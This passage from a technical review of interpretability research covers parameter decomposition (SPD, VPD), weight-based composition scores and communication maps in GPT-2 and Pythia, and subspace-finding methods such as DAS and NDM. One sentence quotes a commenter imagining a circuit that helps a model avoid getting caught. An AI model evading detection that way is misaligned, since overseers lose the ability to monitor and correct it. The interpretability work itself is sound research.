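Each piece reads along one direction v and writes along one direction u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that share dimensions. A second network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece on every input, and SPD then multiplies the piece by

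m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can end up anywhere between fully on and fully off. Training requires the output to stay the same throughout, and it penalises high importance.

The random strengths rule out decompositions that only memorise the model's outputs. Suppose a decomposition had one part for every training example, which reproduced the model's output on that example and was marked as unimportant on all others. With only the important part switched on, the decomposition would reproduce every output perfectly. Under SPD's rule, the other parts would often be partly on as well and would ruin the output.

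Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on toy models where they knew the right answer. In a model that stores five features in two dimensions, SPD found five pieces that pointed in exactly the right directions. Their lengths were within 1% of the correct values, while APD's pieces had been about 10% too short. When they inserted a layer that passes its two-dimensional input on unchanged, SPD correctly added only two pieces for it, out of 20 available.

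The toy model with 50 neurons and 100 inputs was a weaker check, because Bushnaq and colleagues had not known beforehand which answer to expect. APD had split the model's output matrix into about 100 parts, one per input, while SPD treated it as a single block. The researchers think a badly chosen setting led APD to the wrong answer.

### A small language model in 38,912 pieces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a language model with four layers and a stream width of 768. VPD splits the 28 million parameters outside the embedding into 38,912 rank-one pieces. Only about 10,000 of them do anything, and the model needs 205 on average at each token position.

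The main change from SPD is that VPD adds an optimiser, the adversary, to the random strengths. The adversary searches for the most damaging strengths for the supposedly unimportant pieces. Random strengths rarely hit on the worst combination, so using them alone can make a decomposition look more reliable than it is.

The paper tests the result by running the model on various selections of pieces:

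| Pieces switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The 82% shows only that the pieces add up to nearly the right weights. The short description uses about 205 pieces per position, and the 12% is a better measure of how well it works. That result means much of the model's skill depends on pieces marked as unimportant. The 12% still compares well with the 10% for the sparse autoencoder in GPT-4, which replaced only one layer, though the two models differ too much for a precise comparison.

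Other checks were more encouraging. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available varied from half to four times the original, whereas transcoders used nearly every entry they were given. Most pieces respond to a recognisable kind of text. The researchers also edited one piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with "o". This changed the model's predictions on unrelated text less than standard fine-tuning on 10 examples did, but more than fine-tuning on 947 examples did. The researchers admit they picked an easy case.

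The pieces often span several of the model's components. For example, one query piece and one key piece, each spread over several heads, produce much of the tendency to attend to recent tokens. A head may therefore be the wrong unit to put an interface around.

The prompt "The princess lost her crown" shows why the adversary matters. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Without an adversary, the researchers could reduce the explanation to six pieces, which carry the information that a princess is female and that a pronoun is likely after "lost". On their own, these six raised the probability to 0.895, but an adversary that chose the strengths of the other pieces lowered it to less than 0.0005, because the six promote "her" without suppressing the alternatives. A search that allowed for an adversary kept 150 pieces, and the adversary then lowered the probability only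 to 0.443. When the princess was changed to a prince, the search kept 160 pieces, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess explanation.

The full decomposition is much less robust. The adversary could change the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and by 40 after 320 steps. At 40, the predictions no longer resembled the original ones. Some pieces marked as unimportant are therefore very important in certain combinations.

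Interference may make perfect robustness unachievable, however. Each inactive circuit adds a little positive or negative noise, and normally most of it cancels. An adversary could switch off only the circuits with negative noise, and the remaining positive noise could then add up to change the output. This is similar to the gap between typical and worst-case combinations of features. VPD addresses this by making the adversary reuse the same strengths across many inputs, so that it can't exploit the noise on any one input.

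Another weakness is that the rule for when each piece matters is complex, even if the pieces themselves are simple. The network that estimates each piece's importance reads the activations of every layer at every position, including later ones. Judging by its dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

A commenter on the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* objected that the method relies on each piece mattering for only a few tokens, while the circuits most relevant to safety, such as one that helps a model avoid getting caught, might be active much of the time. Someone replied by pointing to the two attention pieces above, which are important on more than 96% of tokens, but conceded that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer if all were always active.

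### Whether mechanisms add up

All three methods assume that a model's weights are the sum of the weights of its mechanisms. Olah and colleagues doubt that this is always true. In their example, a model has to double two features but has only one dimension for both. It stores one feature as a positive number and the other as a negative number, and a single weight of 2 doubles whichever is present. Each mechanism alone would also need a weight of 2, so the shared weight is more like the maximum of the two than their sum, which would be 4.

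We could treat the shared weight as a single mechanism that serves both features. Olah and colleagues find this view appealing but less natural when two features overlap only partly, because their mechanisms then need different sets of weights with only some in common.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports a similar problem in practice, where some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when their reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. VPD discourages this with a penalty that is higher for one piece used half the time than for two pieces each used a quarter of the time. The penalty can work when a piece is the sum of two mechanisms, but not in the doubling example, because splitting the weight of 2 into 1 and 1 would give each mechanism only half the weight it needs.

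The paper also argues more generally that training should keep unrelated circuits in an MLP layer from strongly affecting the same neurons at the same time, because they would corrupt each other's results. A rough measurement supports this. In the first layer, most pairs of pieces seldom drove the same neurons strongly on the same token, and many of the exceptions belonged to the same mechanism or involved a few pieces that interact with nearly all the others. The second layer had many more interactions, and the paper suggests that its decomposition there is faulty. But the measurement takes the pieces as given, so it can't show that splitting the weights into a sum was right.

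Even a perfect decomposition would leave interference between the pieces. Turner and colleagues expect the virtual weights between pieces to include the same kinds of interference as the virtual weights between features. The pieces that VPD found in the four-layer model communicate through only 768 dimensions, so a large virtual weight between two of them doesn't show that one uses what the other writes.

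## Channels between components, measured from the weights

The virtual weights between two attention heads form a matrix, with 768 rows and 768 columns in GPT-2 small. The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, reduces this matrix to one number. Researchers can compute the score for any writer and any later reader without running the model, so using it to look for channels takes little compute. Channels are the low-dimensional subspaces through which one component's output reaches another's input. If only a few components used each channel, channels might serve as interfaces.

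### The composition score

Let W be the matrix with which the earlier component writes and R the matrix with which the later one reads. The score is

C = ||RW|| / (||R|| ||W||)

where ||M|| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. C is 0 if the reader ignores everything the writer can write, and multiplying all the weights of either component by a constant leaves it unchanged. For two neurons, C is the size of the cosine of the angle between the earlier one's write direction and the later one's read direction.

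An attention head writes through W = W_O W_V. An earlier head can influence a later one by three routes, because the later head computes queries, keys and values separately. With W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K for the later head, the dot product of the query at position i and the key at position j is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. Suppose the earlier head wrote a_i and a_j at these positions, and y_i and y_j are the rest of the stream there. Then

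x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = y_iᵀ W_QK y_j + y_iᵀ W_QK a_j + a_iᵀ W_QK y_j + a_iᵀ W_QK a_j

The second term is the key route and the third is the query route. The value route doesn't appear here, because it has no effect on attention.

| Route | Reading matrix R | What the earlier head's output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Key | W_QK | How much other positions attend to this one |
| Query | W_QKᵀ | Where this position attends |
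| Value | W_O W_V of the later head | What the later head copies from this position |

In the fourth term, the earlier head affects both the query and the key. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) proves that a score for this term can't exceed the key score or the query score, so three scores per pair are enough.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) shows what a high score requires. It splits a matrix into rank-one pieces,

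W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each piece reads along v, writes along u and has a strength s, its singular value. Unlike the pieces that SPD and VPD learn, the u's are all at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 pieces. In these terms,

C² = Σ p_k q_l cos²θ_kl

where q_l is the share of the writer's total squared strength in its piece l, p_k is the same share for the reader's piece k, and θ_kl is the angle between the direction that one writes and the direction that the other reads.

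Suppose a writer has strength 3 along (1, 0, 0) and strength 1 along (0, 1, 0). One reader has strength 3 along (1, 0, 0) and 1 along (0, 0, 1), while another has strength 1 along (0, 1, 0) and 3 along (0, 0, 1). Each reader shares one direction with the writer, but the first scores 0.9 and the second 0.1. A score near 1 is possible only if both components put nearly all their strength into one shared direction. Two heads that use the same 64 directions, all with equal strength, score only 0.125.

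### Narrow channels in GPT-2 small

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested the score on heads already known to interact. In the indirect-object task, a duplicate-token head (3.0, meaning layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) detects that "John" has occurred before. Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) use its output, and their output steers the attention of a mover head (9.9) away from "John" and towards "Mary". The whole-matrix scores of these pairs were not reliably higher than those of random heads.

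A narrow channel can easily go unnoticed in a whole-matrix score. Suppose two heads each have 64 directions of equal strength. They share exactly one, and the others are random. Their score is about 0.039, compared with 0.036 for two unrelated heads. But if we score the writer's 64 pieces separately, the one on the shared direction gets 0.125 and the others stay near 0.036.

Merullo and colleagues therefore scored each piece on its own, and the known connections stood out. As an input to the mover head's queries, one piece of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant piece. The duplicate-token head fed into the inhibition heads' values mainly through two of its pieces, and on random text their directions separated repeated tokens from new ones fairly well.

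Editing the weights tested whether the model uses these channels. The measure was the inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the piece of one inhibition head with the highest composition score, by setting its singular value to zero, generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, though the effect was small for head 7.3. A second test deleted all but one piece of each inhibition head. Keeping the pieces with the highest composition scores left an inhibition score of about 0.3, down from 0.7. Keeping those with the largest singular values left only 0.04, so the directions in which these heads write most strongly are not the ones that matter to the mover head.

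The signal in an inhibition channel, at least on this task, is something like a pointer to a position. Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of its channel direction. Moving along the direction one way made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was repeated. The replacement vector came from the weights and contained no information about the prompt. The mover head can therefore use the signal without the computation that normally produces it, which is close to what substitution requires of an interface.

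A similar channel exists in Pythia-160M, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. When Merullo and colleagues added the fully trained channel piece to the same head in earlier copies, inhibition became stronger. This suggests that the direction's meaning changed little during later training.

### A channel with a capacity limit

With two names, a pointer needs to distinguish only two positions. To test more positions, Merullo and colleagues designed a list-recall task. The first sentence of each prompt lists between 3 and 20 objects to buy, the second gives the order in which all but one are bought, and the model has to name the missing object. GPT-2 small gets worse as the list grows, and it tends to choose the last object whether or not it is the missing one.

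Varying a single inhibition channel could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last object. The researchers then combined one channel from each of three inhibition heads and tried every point on a grid in the resulting 3D space. At each point, they ran all the prompts of a given length and recorded which object the mover head attended to most. For short lists, the space divided neatly into one region per list position, and each additional object took up a new wedge between the existing ones. At about 9 or 10 objects, the wedges became small and started to break up.

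When the researchers steered the three channels to the region of this space for the correct object, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on three objects and to about 51% on eight, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on four. They had to know the missing object's position to choose the region, so steering didn't make the model better at finding the object on its own. But the mover head can evidently use a clearer signal than the inhibition heads normally provide.

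The results fit a channel with a capacity limit. A program that stores a list position in a fixed number of bits also has a limit, but each position up to that limit has its own exact code. In this channel, the regions shrink with every object added, so the same vector can point to different objects in lists of different lengths. Unless later components take the list's length into account, the channel's meaning is not stable.

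The limit is probably not the only reason for the errors. Accuracy after steering still fell as lists grew, which could be due to the crowded regions or to mistakes elsewhere in the model. Larger models also did worse on longer lists, but more gradually, and Pythia-6.9B did well up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues did not check whether Pythia-6.9B uses the same mechanism.

Larger models do seem to read some list information through few dimensions. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) applies the same decomposition to Llama-70B, where certain heads select list items that meet a condition, such as belonging to a given profession. Using only a subset of the SVD pieces from the heads' query and key matrices gave a causal effect of 0.766 on data like that used to find the pieces, and 0.752 on other data.

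### Scoring every pair in a model

The search in GPT-2 small started from a circuit that other researchers had spent a long time tracing. Wang instead computed composition scores for every pair of a writer and a later reader in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and three sizes of Pythia, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The writers and readers include heads, individual neurons, and the embedding and unembedding matrices. GPT-2 small has 633 million such pairs and Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion. Rearranging the products so that they mostly involve matrices only as wide as a head makes the computation fast. The largest map took 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

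To judge whether a score is high, Wang compares it with what the same two components would score if one of them were randomly rotated. A rotation keeps the singular values and changes only the directions. Under a random rotation, each cos²θ_kl averages 1/d, and the weights p_k q_l add up to 1, so the expected value of C² is exactly 1/d for every pair. The standard deviation of C² also has an exact formula. Subtracting 1/d from the actual C² and dividing by this standard deviation gives a z-score.

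The table shows the percentage of head pairs with a z-score of at least 2, followed by the percentage at −2 or below.

| Model | Key route | Query route | Value route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-2 small, trained | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| Pythia-160M after 1,000 steps | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| Pythia-160M after 4,000 steps | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
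| Pythia-160M after 143,000 steps | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |

Averaged over the three routes, 70 to 89% of the head pairs in each trained model score above 2 or below −2. Wang calls pairs with low scores avoidant, because their subspaces overlap less than random ones would. High scores appear within the first thousand training steps, while most avoidance develops later. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of avoidant pairs on the value route grew from 0% at 1,000 steps to 9% at 4,000 and 50% at the end of training.

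Avoidance could be a learned form of non-interference, but if so, it is a weak one. For one pair of GPT-2 heads that Wang examined closely, complete separation would give a z-score of −36. The median avoidant pair on the value route has a z-score of −10, which on that scale means its squared score is still about 72% of its chance level. High z-scores can also correspond to modest overlap. The pair Wang examined has a z-score of 15.7, but its squared score is only about 44% above chance. The scale differs from pair to pair, but a z-score mostly reflects how sure we can be that the overlap isn't random, rather than how large it is.

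Neurons look quite different from heads. Nearly all of the 623 million neuron pairs in GPT-2 small overlap about as much as random directions would, which supports using random directions to estimate typical interference. But 2,066 pairs have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, when none would be expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activations of these pairs have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

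Almost half of GPT-2's head scores are significantly above the random baseline, so Wang uses a stricter standard to decide which pairs to connect on the map. Wang compares each pair only with pairs that use the same route and are the same number of layers apart, and applies a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. In GPT-2 small, this leaves 1,051 connections, or edges, out of 28,512. They are often long, with a median of five layers between writer and reader.

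### Whether the communities are modules

A standard algorithm for finding clusters in networks divided the connected heads of GPT-2 small into five communities of 19 to 38 heads. Each community spans at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contains all five heads that Wang identified as induction heads from their behaviour, and two of the three name movers. This makes it a candidate module that somebody could find without knowing what it does.

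Wang tested the community by freezing heads, which means replacing the mix of values a head gathers with its average. Each prompt was a sequence of 128 random tokens followed by the same sequence. A model that performs induction has a much lower loss on the second copy, so the drop in loss measures this ability. Freezing all 30 heads removed 94.7% of the drop, while freezing random sets of heads from the same layers removed a median of 1.9%. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%.

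The other 25 heads include 4.11, which records the previous token. Freezing 4.11 alone removed 1.9% of the difference, and freezing the remaining 24 removed 13.5%, which is less than one of the random control sets removed. Freezing all 25 removed 72.9%. Head 4.11 and the other 24 can therefore largely compensate for each other, much as in self-repair. The map placed them in the same community from the weights alone, which is the best evidence that the communities reflect how the heads function.

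The results are less clear-cut in other models. The table shows what percentage of the induction ability each intervention removed. The last column gives the median for random sets of heads outside the community, each the same size as the community.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 94.7 | 2.4 |
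| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 108.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 101.3 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 86.2 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 97.1 | 2.9 |

GPT-2 medium is a clear success, because freezing the five best-known heads removes little, while freezing their whole community removes nearly everything. In GPT-2 large and Pythia-2.8B, the community is not much of a module, because it contains a quarter or more of all heads. Freezing it in GPT-2 large also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats (units of loss using natural logarithms), so much else in the model depends on it. For comparison, assigning equal probability to all of the roughly 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of 10.8 nats.

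Even in GPT-2 small, the communities are far from separate. Their modularity, the share of edges inside communities minus the share expected by chance, is 0.283. If heads in different communities have about equally many edges, roughly half of all edges run between communities. Wang ablated only the community whose function was known in advance, so it is unclear whether the other four have their own functions.

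Showing that a group of heads is necessary doesn't show where its boundary should be. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that in Pythia 1B, ablating either of two non-overlapping sets of heads brings induction to near zero. The measurement is crude, because the model got only about 4% of these predictions right before ablation. One set contains previous-token heads and the other contains the induction heads that depend on them, so removing either set plausibly stops the whole process. The result would be the same whether these steps belong to one module or several.

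### Two dimensions that carry more than induction

Wang also used the scores to look for directions important to the whole model. For each direction, the method sums the squared scores with every head's query, key, value and output matrices and with the embedding and unembedding. It keeps the ten orthogonal directions with the highest totals. Because induction depends on positions, it then selects the two that overlap most with position information relative to token information. For Pythia, the position information comes from running the model on random tokens, so in that case the method does not rely on weights alone.

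Deleting these two dimensions before every layer and before the unembedding removed 82 to 96% of the induction ability in six models. Deleting two random dimensions removed at most 3%.

| Model | Induction ability removed | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 |
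| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 |

The right-hand column rules out a private channel for induction. A 1.3-nat rise in loss means the model typically gives the correct next token less than a third of its former probability. In Pythia-2.8B, the loss rises 9.7 nats above its normal level, so the damaged model is probably no better than uniform guessing, and almost any ability would disappear from a model in that state.

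The GPT-2 results are more specific. In GPT-2 large, the deletion left the loss on the first copy of the random tokens almost unchanged, at 12.48 instead of 12.54, but raised the loss on the second copy from 0.26 to 10.25. Induction depends heavily on these two dimensions, but so do other functions, which is unsurprising because the method starts with the directions that the most components share. Since nearly every component reads these dimensions, they resemble a global variable more than an interface.

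Some of the damage may come from rescaling in layer normalisation rather than from losing information in these dimensions. In Pythia-6.9B, one direction in the deleted plane lies close to the two coordinates with the largest values in the stream (cosine 0.84). Deleting such a direction can greatly shrink σ, which rescales everything else. The effect also isn't always specific to the deleted plane. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the two main directions of the position information removed slightly more of the induction ability (87.9%) than deleting the original plane, and did less harm to ordinary text.

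### Why whole-matrix scores sometimes work

Merullo and colleagues found whole-matrix scores too noisy to identify heads known to interact, while Wang used them to recover known connections between induction heads and their inputs. The results differ partly because they studied different routes. The channels that stood out after the decomposition run through queries and values. The same method found no dominant piece in the key route from the previous-token head 4.11 to the induction head 5.5. Yet in the communication map, 4.11 has the highest key score of any component writing to each induction head.

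*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) provides evidence that helps reconcile the two. The projection kernel ignores singular values and sums cos²θ over the 64 principal angles between two subspaces. Two subspaces that share exactly five directions and are otherwise orthogonal score 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap is high between the subspace head 4.11 writes to and the subspaces several induction heads read through their keys.

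The two findings are compatible if the key channel is broad. An inhibition channel needs to carry little more than a position, so one direction can be enough. An induction head's keys have to identify which of about 50,000 tokens came just before each position, which may take many directions. The whole matrices would then overlap noticeably, even though no single piece stood out. The decomposition could also obscure the channel, because SVD fits its directions to one head's matrix, and a channel that lies between those directions would show up as several medium scores.

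Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested how well each measure finds the 36 heads in GPT-2 small with known roles, using a standard accuracy metric that is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one. Composition scores got 0.352 for keys, but only 0.227 for queries and 0.215 for values. Subspace overlap did better on all three routes, averaging 0.395 compared with 0.265 for composition scores. Whole-matrix composition scores therefore contain some information about key channels but hardly any about the routes where Merullo and colleagues found them noisy. Only already known connections count as correct in these tests, so a measure that finds real but unknown channels would look worse than it is.

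Composition scores can be noisy in small models too. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) compares them with ablations in a network with two layers of eight heads. The scores recovered the most important connections but were "way noisier" overall. The same study trained a second layer on top of a finished first layer, which went much faster if both layers had started from the same random seed. Finished first layers from other seeds computed much the same information, but the second layer apparently had to relearn which subspaces held it. Nothing fixes which directions a part uses, so parts that do the same job in different networks are not interchangeable.

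### Possible and actual traffic

Wang stresses that the map shows which components could influence each other, not which ones do on a given input. A high score doesn't show how often the writer is active, whether another component cancels its output, or what the signal means.

The scores also leave out some of the computation, including the division by σ in layer normalisation. This division changes the strength of a reader's connections from one text to the next, but not their ranking. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) tested the effect of such changes in models trained to do addition. Changing the lengths of the vectors inside attention heads by up to about 10% switched a head's attention to a different token in about 1% of cases. In Pythia and most newer models, each head also rotates its queries and keys by an amount that depends on their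 positions, so no single matrix describes how they combine. Merullo and colleagues name this as a limit of their method. The formula behind the communication map ignores the rotation, so the map's key and query scores are less reliable for Pythia than for GPT-2.

A high score can also have an uninteresting cause. In the analysis by Yamagiwa and colleagues, head 4.7 of GPT-2 small has strong connections to many earlier and later heads, but it attends mostly to its own position. It may therefore do little more than copy information that later heads could have read from the stream anyway.

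Even so, the rankings are better than random selection. Wang ranked all neurons in GPT-2 small by their scores as inputs to the five induction heads. Freezing the top 1,000 removed 19.5% of the induction ability, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. Freezing the top 100 removed less than 1%, so a short list of the highest-scoring neurons would miss nearly all of the effect.

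Head 8.3 in GPT-2 small shows how hard it is to interpret a single high score. One of its pieces connects to the mover head's queries more strongly than any other head does, including the inhibition heads. But when Merullo and colleagues removed this piece, the inhibition score changed by less than 0.01. On text where 8.3 is active, they found that it attends to words that could plausibly come next. In a sentence about reading, it gave about 35% of its attention to a noun like "book", compared with about 5% for nouns that didn't fit the verb. Adding a large multiple of its channel direction raised the mover head's attention to such words from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect varied a lot between examples. The channel may well be real but unrelated to the indirect-object task, which the weights alone could not have shown.

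## Finding subspaces that behave like variables

Finding a channel in the weights does not show what it carries. Merullo and colleagues needed further experiments to learn that the inhibition channels in GPT-2 small hold something like a position. Other methods start from a model's activations and look for subspaces that behave like variables in a program, each holding one kind of information whose value changes from text to text. Such a subspace would have a stable meaning, though any number of components might still read from it or write to it.

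### Testing a variable that someone proposes

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which checks whether a network stores a variable that a researcher has in mind. In the indirect-object task, for example, the variable might be the name that occurs twice. The search goes as follows:

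1. Write down a simple algorithm for the task that uses the proposed variable.
2. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k, and start with any k-dimensional subspace.
3. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. The base could be the sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary, and the source the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary".
4. Replace the part of the base's activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of the source's activation, and let the run on the base continue.
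5. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base if its variable had the value from the source. Here the repeated name becomes "Mary", so the answer should change from "Mary" to "John".
6. Use gradient descent to rotate the subspace so that the network's output moves closer to that answer, and repeat with many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

If P is the projection onto the subspace, the swap in step 4 is

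new activation = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

The final score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

A network with two neurons shows why the rotation matters. It computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. If h₁ stored the first input, then with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying h₁ from the source would make the answer "true". But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". This happens because the neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Projecting onto the direction (0.94, 0.34) recovers x₁ exactly, and swapping along that direction gives the right answer for every pair of inputs.

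In a harder test, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. They hypothesized that the network stores one variable per pair, recording whether its two objects are equal. DAS scored up to 100% for this hypothesis in the first layer, compared with 73% for the best match with individual neurons and 50% for chance. The researchers also used DAS to reject the hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object, for which the score never rose above 55%. These scores are the best of three runs on the pairs used for the search, so they may be slightly too high.

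A perfect score does not show that a subspace encodes only the proposed variable. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of the language model BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car". They proposed a true-or-false variable for whether the first word ("taxi") entails the second ("car"), and DAS found a 64-dimensional subspace for it with a score of 100%. A second search inside that subspace then found a part that carried the identity of one of the words, with a score of 97%. The model was passing on both words, and later layers could compute the entailment from them. The same search found no such part in the network that compares pairs, which does seem to pass on only the result of the comparison.

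This is like the difference in software between a function that returns an answer and one that returns its raw data. Either can serve as an interface, but a reader of the raw data can use it for much more than the researcher's algorithm allows for.

DAS can also find structure that training didn't create. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed at chance. It failed when the hidden layer was small, but its score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. A wide enough layer contains some direction that happens to change the output as required. In trained models too, a subspace can steer the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which researchers call the patching illusion.

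The original method requires researchers to find the right k by trial and error, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns k along with the rotation. DAS is still used, for example in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which applies it to the residual stream to study how models choose the right pronoun. The more basic limitation remains that DAS finds only variables somebody has proposed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes it as a "what-then-where" method, because the researcher first decides what the model computes and then searches for where that happens. In the heating controller, this would be like having to guess that the program stores a temperature before searching for `temp`.

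### Groups of features that exclude one another

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) introduces neighbor distance minimization (NDM), a method intended to avoid the guess. NDM divides the residual stream at one layer into orthogonal subspaces using only recorded activations.

It relies on the fact that features which are never active together can overlap with little harm. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "under". Such features form groups, and features from different groups are often active together, so the best arrangement would give each group its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, with a lot of overlap between the features inside it. Each group would behave like a variable, and its features would be the variable's possible values.

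Huang and Hahn tested the premise on the toy model that reconstructs its features as ReLU(WᵀWf + b). They used 40 features in 12 dimensions, split into two groups of 20. On each input, each group had a 75% chance of having one active feature and otherwise had none. The trained model stored each group in five dimensions, and features from different groups were always orthogonal. The model reconstructed all but 5.9% of the variance.

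The separation depended on how often the groups were active and how many dimensions were available. When each group was inactive 75% of the time instead of 25%, the groups overlapped somewhat. With four groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features, the groups stayed fairly separate in 12 dimensions. In 10 dimensions, the two larger groups overlapped, and the unexplained variance rose from 6.6% to 16.6%. If a language model has far more groups than its residual stream can hold at right angles, some of them may have to overlap too.

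Transformers can learn such a division even when the tokens don't reveal it. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. Each combination of the processes' outputs had its own token, one of 432, and nothing about the tokens showed that they had five parts. To predict well, a model has to track the probable state of each process. Each process has three possible states, so their probabilities take two numbers to represent. Tracking the five processes separately therefore takes 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

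The trained models used about 10 dimensions, with an orthogonal subspace for each process. They did so even when the stream had 480 dimensions, more than enough for the alternative. Shai and colleagues then changed the processes so that tracking them separately lost some accuracy. The models still began with separate subspaces and only gradually added dimensions to recover that accuracy.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) suggests a possible reason for this orthogonality. It studies models that either recognise a task from training or extrapolate to a new one. Later layers use one subspace to identify the training task. Other information in that subspace would corrupt their predictions, so training should push it into orthogonal directions. The orthogonality is absent early in training and develops as the model learns to extrapolate. This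 fits the explanation, which the paper offers tentatively and does not prove.

These results make the premise of NDM plausible, but they show only that models keep a few variables apart when there is plenty of space. The five processes needed just 10 of at least 120 dimensions, whereas a language model's residual stream is much more crowded.

### Dividing the stream by the distance between neighbours

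NDM looks for the division that makes activations cluster most tightly within each subspace. Let R be a rotation, and cut the coordinates of Rh into blocks, one for each subspace. NDM chooses R to minimise

average over h of Σ_s ‖(Rh)_s − (Rh′)_s‖

where (Rh)_s is block s, and h′ is the other activation that comes closest to h in that block. The nearest neighbour can be a different activation in each block.

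Suppose a horizontal plane holds three mutually exclusive features, and the vertical axis holds two others. If we look only at the plane, every activation lies on one of three lines, because at most one of the plane's features is active at a time. With 1,000 activations and lines of length 1, the nearest neighbour is typically about 0.0015 away. If we wrongly pair one horizontal axis with the vertical one, the points spread over an area, because the two groups of features vary independently. In a square with sides of length 1, the nearest neighbour would be about 0.016 away, ten times as far.

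The method also makes sense if features don't form neat groups. Total correlation measures how much several variables depend on one another:

total correlation = H(block 1) + … + H(block S) − H(whole space)

Here H is entropy, which is lower when values are more concentrated. Small distances between neighbours indicate low entropy. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the entropy of the blocks also lowers the total correlation. We can therefore see NDM as a search for the most independent subspaces. This is only a heuristic, because entropy depends on the logarithm of the distances, whereas NDM minimises the distances themselves.

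The rotation doesn't determine how many subspaces there should be, so NDM starts with many small ones of equal size and merges some of them during training. It regularly estimates the mutual information between each pair, which measures how much information one gives about the other, and divides this by the pair's total number of dimensions. It merges pairs that score above a threshold and continues training until no pair exceeds it. In the toy model with two groups, NDM started with six two-dimensional subspaces and merged them into two six-dimensional ones, one for each group. With four groups in 12 dimensions, the pairs that belonged together scored 0.55 and 0.49, and all other pairs scored below 0.03. In larger toy models with 160 and 400 features, NDM came close to the right division but sometimes got stuck before reaching it.

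### Tests in language models

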